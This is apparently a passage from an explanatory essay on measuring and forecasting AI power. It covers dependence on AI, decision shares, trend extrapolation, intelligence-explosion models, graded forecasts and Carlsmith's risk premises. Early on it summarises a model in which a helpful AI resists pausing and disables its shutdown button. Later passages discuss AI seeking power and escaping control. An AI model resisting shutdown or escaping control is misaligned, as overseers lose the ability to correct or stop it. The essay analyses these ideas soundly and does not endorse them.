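There is some indirect evidence of how much people would lose without AI. Many of the programmers METR tried to recruit no longer wanted to work without it, which suggests that they thought they would lose a lot. The cutoff in June was a natural experiment, but it affected only Anthropic's newest models, and customers could turn to older ones or to other companies. It could have shown how much customers lose without one supplier, which is what matters for Anthropic's power. They would probably lose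 much more without any AI, and that loss matters more for people's dependence on the technology.

Heitzig and Potham's formula could express this loss in bits, as the difference between a person's power with the AI and without it. They also show that a system could resist being switched off because it is so useful. In their model, a system that tries to maximise human power usually lets people pause it, but may refuse if they would lose too much power during the pause. For most settings of the model, it also disables the button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help permanently.

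### Share of decisions

According to Anthropic, about 73% of the actions taken by its customers' agents appeared to involve a person in some way. People may have made a smaller share of the decisions, because someone can be involved without deciding anything, as when a housing adviser approves every answer without reading it.

The charity could run an experiment on old files to measure how often the model's recommendation determines what its advisers say. Half the advisers would see the model's real recommendation, and the other half would see a different but defensible one. If 70% of the first group advised settling and 30% of the second did, the recommendation would determine the advice in about 40% of cases. Like the Banzhaf index, this measures how often changing one party's input would change the result.

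Such an experiment would still miss power over which options people consider. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). The user decides, but Claude has already narrowed the options, and an approach it left out may never come up, much as pollution controls seldom came up in Gary.

The experiment would also miss the developer's power, because it looks at one charity at a time. Suppose 500 charities each handle 1,000 cases a year with the same model, and the developer changes one instruction so that an extra 2% of tenants settle. Each charity would see 20 more settlements, which it might easily put down to chance. Across all 500 charities, the developer would have changed the outcome of 10,000 cases, ten times as many as any one charity handles in a year.

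## Forecasts of how powerful AI will become

The housing charity can switch off its legal model for a week to find out how much it depends on it, but it can't do that with the model it will be using in 2035. Anyone who wants to know how powerful that model will be has to forecast. Critics often dismiss forecasts about advanced AI as speculation, which can mean several things:

- Nothing of the same kind has happened before. An insurer can estimate next year's house fires from thousands of past ones, but nobody has records of AI systems taking over countries.
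- The forecast extends a trend well past the data, as when someone infers from five years of test results what models will do in twenty.
- Its terms are undefined. If nobody has said what "transform society" means, people can argue forever about whether it has happened.
- It depends on a long chain of steps, any of which could fail.

A speculative claim can still be true, and it can be worth acting on. In 2006 nobody had good grounds for saying that AI would beat one of the world's best Go players within ten years, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. A town might build a wall against a flood higher than any on record, even though such a flood is speculative.

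### Losing the "if"

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann thinks that people who discuss future technology often start with an "if" and then forget it. His example in *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) is research into ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, which assumes that the research will succeed.

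Nordmann also objects to extending growth curves from one field to another. In 2002 paralysed patients with electrodes could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The minutes of one workshop include a calculation that at this rate they would communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that controlling a device by concentrating is different in kind from transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. The workshop's date was too early, but its forecast was closer than Nordmann's criticism suggests. In 2023 two research teams decoded patients' attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, nearly half the speed of conversation.

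One argument Nordmann criticizes is Nick Bostrom's claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could easily be false, so we should consider the alternative. Nordmann thinks this treats a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and he calls the prospect of such AI "incredible". Bostrom's warning has held up better than that description, but Nordmann is right that not knowing whether something will happen doesn't make it 50% likely.

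Bareis and colleagues apply Nordmann's criticism to the literature on existential risk from AI. They think its scenarios cannot be proved or disproved, so readers can only judge how plausible they are. This is true of scenarios without a date or definitions, but a claim that AI will outperform the best experts by 2030 can turn out to be false.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and shouldn't go to remote possibilities. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, similarly warns that unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics can do harm by diverting attention from urgent problems. But an unlikely outcome may deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. A 1% chance of losing £10 million is worth about as much trouble to avoid as a certain loss of £100,000. And if ethicists waited until a technology was likely, scientists would get no guidance while they were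 still deciding what to build.

This reply doesn't justify the reasoning that Nordmann attacks, because it needs at least a rough estimate of the chance that the catastrophe will happen. Without one, people could demand action against any catastrophe by imagining it to be large enough.

### How far ahead to look

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar suggests keeping forecasts within a "technological horizon", the range of possible futures that we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and institutions. Researchers who stay within it can ask what hazards and opportunities a plausible extension of today's systems would bring if companies released it into the world as it is. They don't have to predict how everything will turn out.

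Lazar's example of a successful warning concerns biased software. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies. The harm so far has been smaller than people might have feared, partly because of that work. A warning that people heed can therefore look like a false alarm afterwards, which makes it harder to judge how accurate past forecasts were.

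Lazar thinks AI able to transform every part of society is probably near enough to anticipate, because there is a real prospect of it within a decade, and it would probably resemble today's systems and arrive in a world much like ours. Lazar still compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. If AI speeds up its own development, it becomes doubtful that the systems and the world would be so familiar. If a year's research brought a decade's worth of progress, the systems at the end of that year might have little in common with those at the start, and ethicists would have had only months to study them.

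### Extending the line and asking the experts

People most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at an MIT research centre, the speaker assumed that this length doubles every seven months and predicted that a model would manage a full day of intellectual work in early 2027.

OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. An eight-hour horizon is 12 times as long, or about 3.6 doublings. At seven months each, those doublings take 25 months and end in January 2027. At METR's later estimate of 131 days each, they take 15 months and end in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, though that estimate is very uncertain. The forecast at the faster rate was about right, but the one at the slower rate would have been nearly a year late, and the gap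 between the two grows with every further doubling.

Surveys of experts have a different weakness, in that their results may depend heavily on the wording of the question. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Futures of Intelligence, 2026) reports that the median forecast for AI that can fully automate all occupations is more than seventy years later than the one for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Some gap makes sense, because many occupations involve physical work. But seventy years seems too long, since AI that can do all cognitive tasks could do the research needed to design robots. Respondents may have pictured something quite different when they read the word "occupation", in which case the forecasts reflect the wording as much as expectations about AI.

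### If AI speeds up AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. Let *E* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

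*A* = *E*^*r*

so that each doubling of total effort brings *r* doublings of quality. If AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and then 48 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. An explosion therefore requires high returns to research as well as AI that improves AI.

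Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives reasons to expect low returns. Good ideas get harder to find. To keep doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments and new chip factories. Hardware also faces physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

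That last objection depends on the scale. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad's other points are stronger. They are good reasons to doubt that an explosion could continue for long, but they don't rule out a few years of very fast progress before the limits take hold, which might be enough to matter.

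In November 2025 a sceptic could also point out that nothing of the kind had happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that self-improvement experiments brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major advance in model design. El Louadi adds that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the best models were close to the highest possible score on that test, so the gains had to shrink.

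METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speedup. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI coding most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

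The last two figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it. METR's finding is better evidence that AI speeds up AI research, and it makes El Louadi's argument outdated. But we can't infer *r* from METR's finding, because the pace would jump when AI first took over part of the work even if returns were low. To distinguish an explosion from a single jump, we would need to see further speed-ups, each arriving sooner than the last.

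### Who was too early and who was too late

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which it had settled five by September. Four had failed: Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

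In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scores forecasts against 18 months of progress and reaches almost the opposite verdict. He finds that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

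These verdicts are compatible. The ledger collects the predictions that got the most attention, and people attract attention by making extreme ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Amodei, for example, said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still judges the prediction clearly wrong, and it was wrong as a claim about all programmers.

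Sceptics' forecasts were worst in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, in 88 hours. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which dates from 1859. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof was more than 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of successful independent checks within a week.

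Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Many people expected AI to reach Olympiad gold in mathematics much later than it did, but they also expected that ability to bring nearly every other ability with it. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel describes how in 2023 he asked Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would just be AGI. Sanderson correctly answered that the medal would be one more benchmark, with no sudden moment when everything changed. By late 2026 AI could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, yet no model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any of Epoch's test tasks.

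### Patel, Legg and Erdil in November 2026

Three forecasts from one month show how much predictions depend on what people are forecasting. Mowshowitz asks "time until what?" in *Quickly, There's No Time* to make the same point.

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate for AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. His estimate is for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and reports that Legg expects AI with the full range of human ability three to six years later. The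 researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates in a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
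| Erdil | Full automation | As likely before 2040 as after |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, since an AI might do what most people can do without surpassing every expert. Patel and Erdil disagree more directly. Much of the wider disagreement is about whether AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields.

Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of proofs is worth less to them than a new concept. AI companies just want to know which changes make training cheaper or models smarter. A system that kept combining known ideas and testing the results would be very useful to them, even if it never produced a profound idea.

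The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this would change much outside the laboratory. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he compares AI to a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. If intelligence is largely many separate skills, AI will have to learn most jobs one at a time. Hanson also suggests that the speed-up METR measured might be a one-time jump or reflect companies targeting the measurements. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. That would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature.

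One reader objected that people with real jobs were not seeing anything like what the essay described. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that present models can't automate all office work, because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. The forecast is that automated research would soon supply those abilities. The models' weak research in Epoch's November test counts against the version of that forecast with the shortest timeline, but is weaker evidence about 2030.

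Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but denies that any milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but not the most likely outcome, and that a plan is bad if it fails either with superintelligence in 2027 or without it. This seems the right way to use forecasts that differ by a decade. For example, the charity could have its advisers regularly practice working without AI, which would be useful whether Patel or Erdil is right.

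### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Forecasts of capability are only part of a forecast of catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, planning AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
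| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Practically all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. That is a nearly sevenfold difference, yet most people couldn't say whether they were 40% or 50% confident in a premise like these. Carlsmith's own high and low estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

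The table also shows that evidence about capability can settle only a little. Even if the progress of 2026 made us certain of the first two premises, the original 5.1% would rise only to 9.9%. The other four premises are about what systems would try to do, whether people could stop them, and how bad the result would be, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence about any of those.

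Some people think that multiplying the premises' probabilities makes the answer too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. People also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 60% chance for each of premises 3 and 5, or safe, with a 20% chance for each. Each premise alone then gets 40%. But if premise 3 is true, the world is three times as likely to be dangerous as safe, so premise 5 should get 50%. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, which is why Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two.

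Others could object that six premises are too few. Premise 5 requires that AI systems overcome their opponents, that people fail to recover, that the loss reaches practically everyone and that it is permanent. Giving each of these four conditions a 60% probability would lower the premise from 40% to 13%, and the whole argument to 1.7%. A commenter on *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* similarly proposes forecasting the parts of AGI separately, such as continual learning and planning, and guesses that most people would then give later dates. Carlsmith has similar doubts, because the story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and because most of the people he discusses it with were already worried.

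A version with only three premises gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. Carlsmith chose these numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the match is not independent confirmation. Neither complaint shows whether the true figure is higher or lower. Multiplying the premises does help show where two people disagree. If one says 1% and the other 30%, they can compare their probabilities for each premise and may find that nearly all of the gap comes from premise 3.

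### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but there is no such theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, which they think makes a guess look more precise than it is.

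A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their forecasts of rare events, because it takes a great many such forecasts to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none of them happens, we have learned little about which forecaster is better, because that outcome had a 37% chance by the first forecaster's estimates and a 90% chance by the second's.

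The estimates are far apart. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 20%, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* reports that professional forecasters put it below 1%. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist) says the risk by 2050 is "literally zero", although he expects AI to start improving itself within a year. He argues that competition and the cost of data centres will keep any one AI from gaining control of the future. That might justify a low estimate, but not zero, because someone who starts at zero can't later raise the estimate without being inconsistent, whatever happens.

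The superforecasters in Todd's review underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did. If the professional forecasters are like them, their estimate is somewhat less trustworthy, though someone who is wrong about when AI will prove theorems could still be right that people would survive AI.

Carlsmith responds to those who reject such numbers by arguing that our actions amount to bets about the future whether or not we state the odds, and that a phrase like "significant risk" can hide that one person means 2% and another 50%. He asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative and uses them mainly to make disagreement productive.

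Policymakers also may not need an exact probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would halve the chance of a £1 billion loss. It is worth buying if that chance is above 0.2%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% can agree. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right, and these often pass this test. Their objection is strongest against very costly policies. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might be sensible if the risk is 20% and foolish if it is 0.1%, and nobody has a method reliable enough to settle which number everyone should accept.

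### Predictions that could fail

The forecast "AI will be very powerful" can't be proven wrong, because whatever happens, someone can say that AI is powerful in some sense or soon will be. To make it testable, a forecaster has to specify which system or systems it covers, what they will do, under what conditions, by when, and who will judge.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had trouble agreeing on the terms of a bet about AI replacing knowledge workers. The claim was that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs had a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, with mass replacement of workers to follow some years later. One reader combined the forecasts to get a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of all knowledge workers by 2030. They then had to decide what "knowledge work" meant and whether to count jobs that don't exist yet. They also had to consider whether the winnings would be worth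 anything by 2030.

The thresholds below are invented, but each prediction is about one kind of power and could turn out false.

| Loose claim | A version that could fail |
|---|---|
| AI will match professionals | By the end of 2027, one model meets Epoch's standard for employees on 8 of its 11 tasks, in a single attempt without help |
| AI will improve itself faster and faster | Progress at Anthropic doubles in pace again by November 2027, and once more within the following nine months |
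| AI will transform the economy | American output per hour grows by more than 5% a year for three years running before 2035 |
| AI will escape human control | Before 2030, an AI system keeps running for 30 days after its developer and a government have both tried to stop it |
| AI will make one company dominant | For a full year before 2030, no rival sells a model as good as the leader's model of 12 months earlier |

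If the prediction about employees came true and the one about output failed, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. If the first three came true and the fourth failed, AI would be extremely capable and useful but still under control, at least until 2030. Nobody would be alive to confirm a prediction of extinction, so people who fear it need to name earlier signs, such as the 30 days in the table, and say how much less they would worry if those signs never appeared.

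The outcome of one forecast shouldn't change anyone's mind completely. Suppose one person gives an event a 65% chance and another gives it 20%. If it happens, the result favors the first person's view by a factor of 3.25, and if it doesn't, it favors the second's by a factor of about 2.3. Legg's forecast can be checked at the start of 2028, but this comparison will be useful only if people have agreed beforehand on which tasks a minimal AGI has to do.
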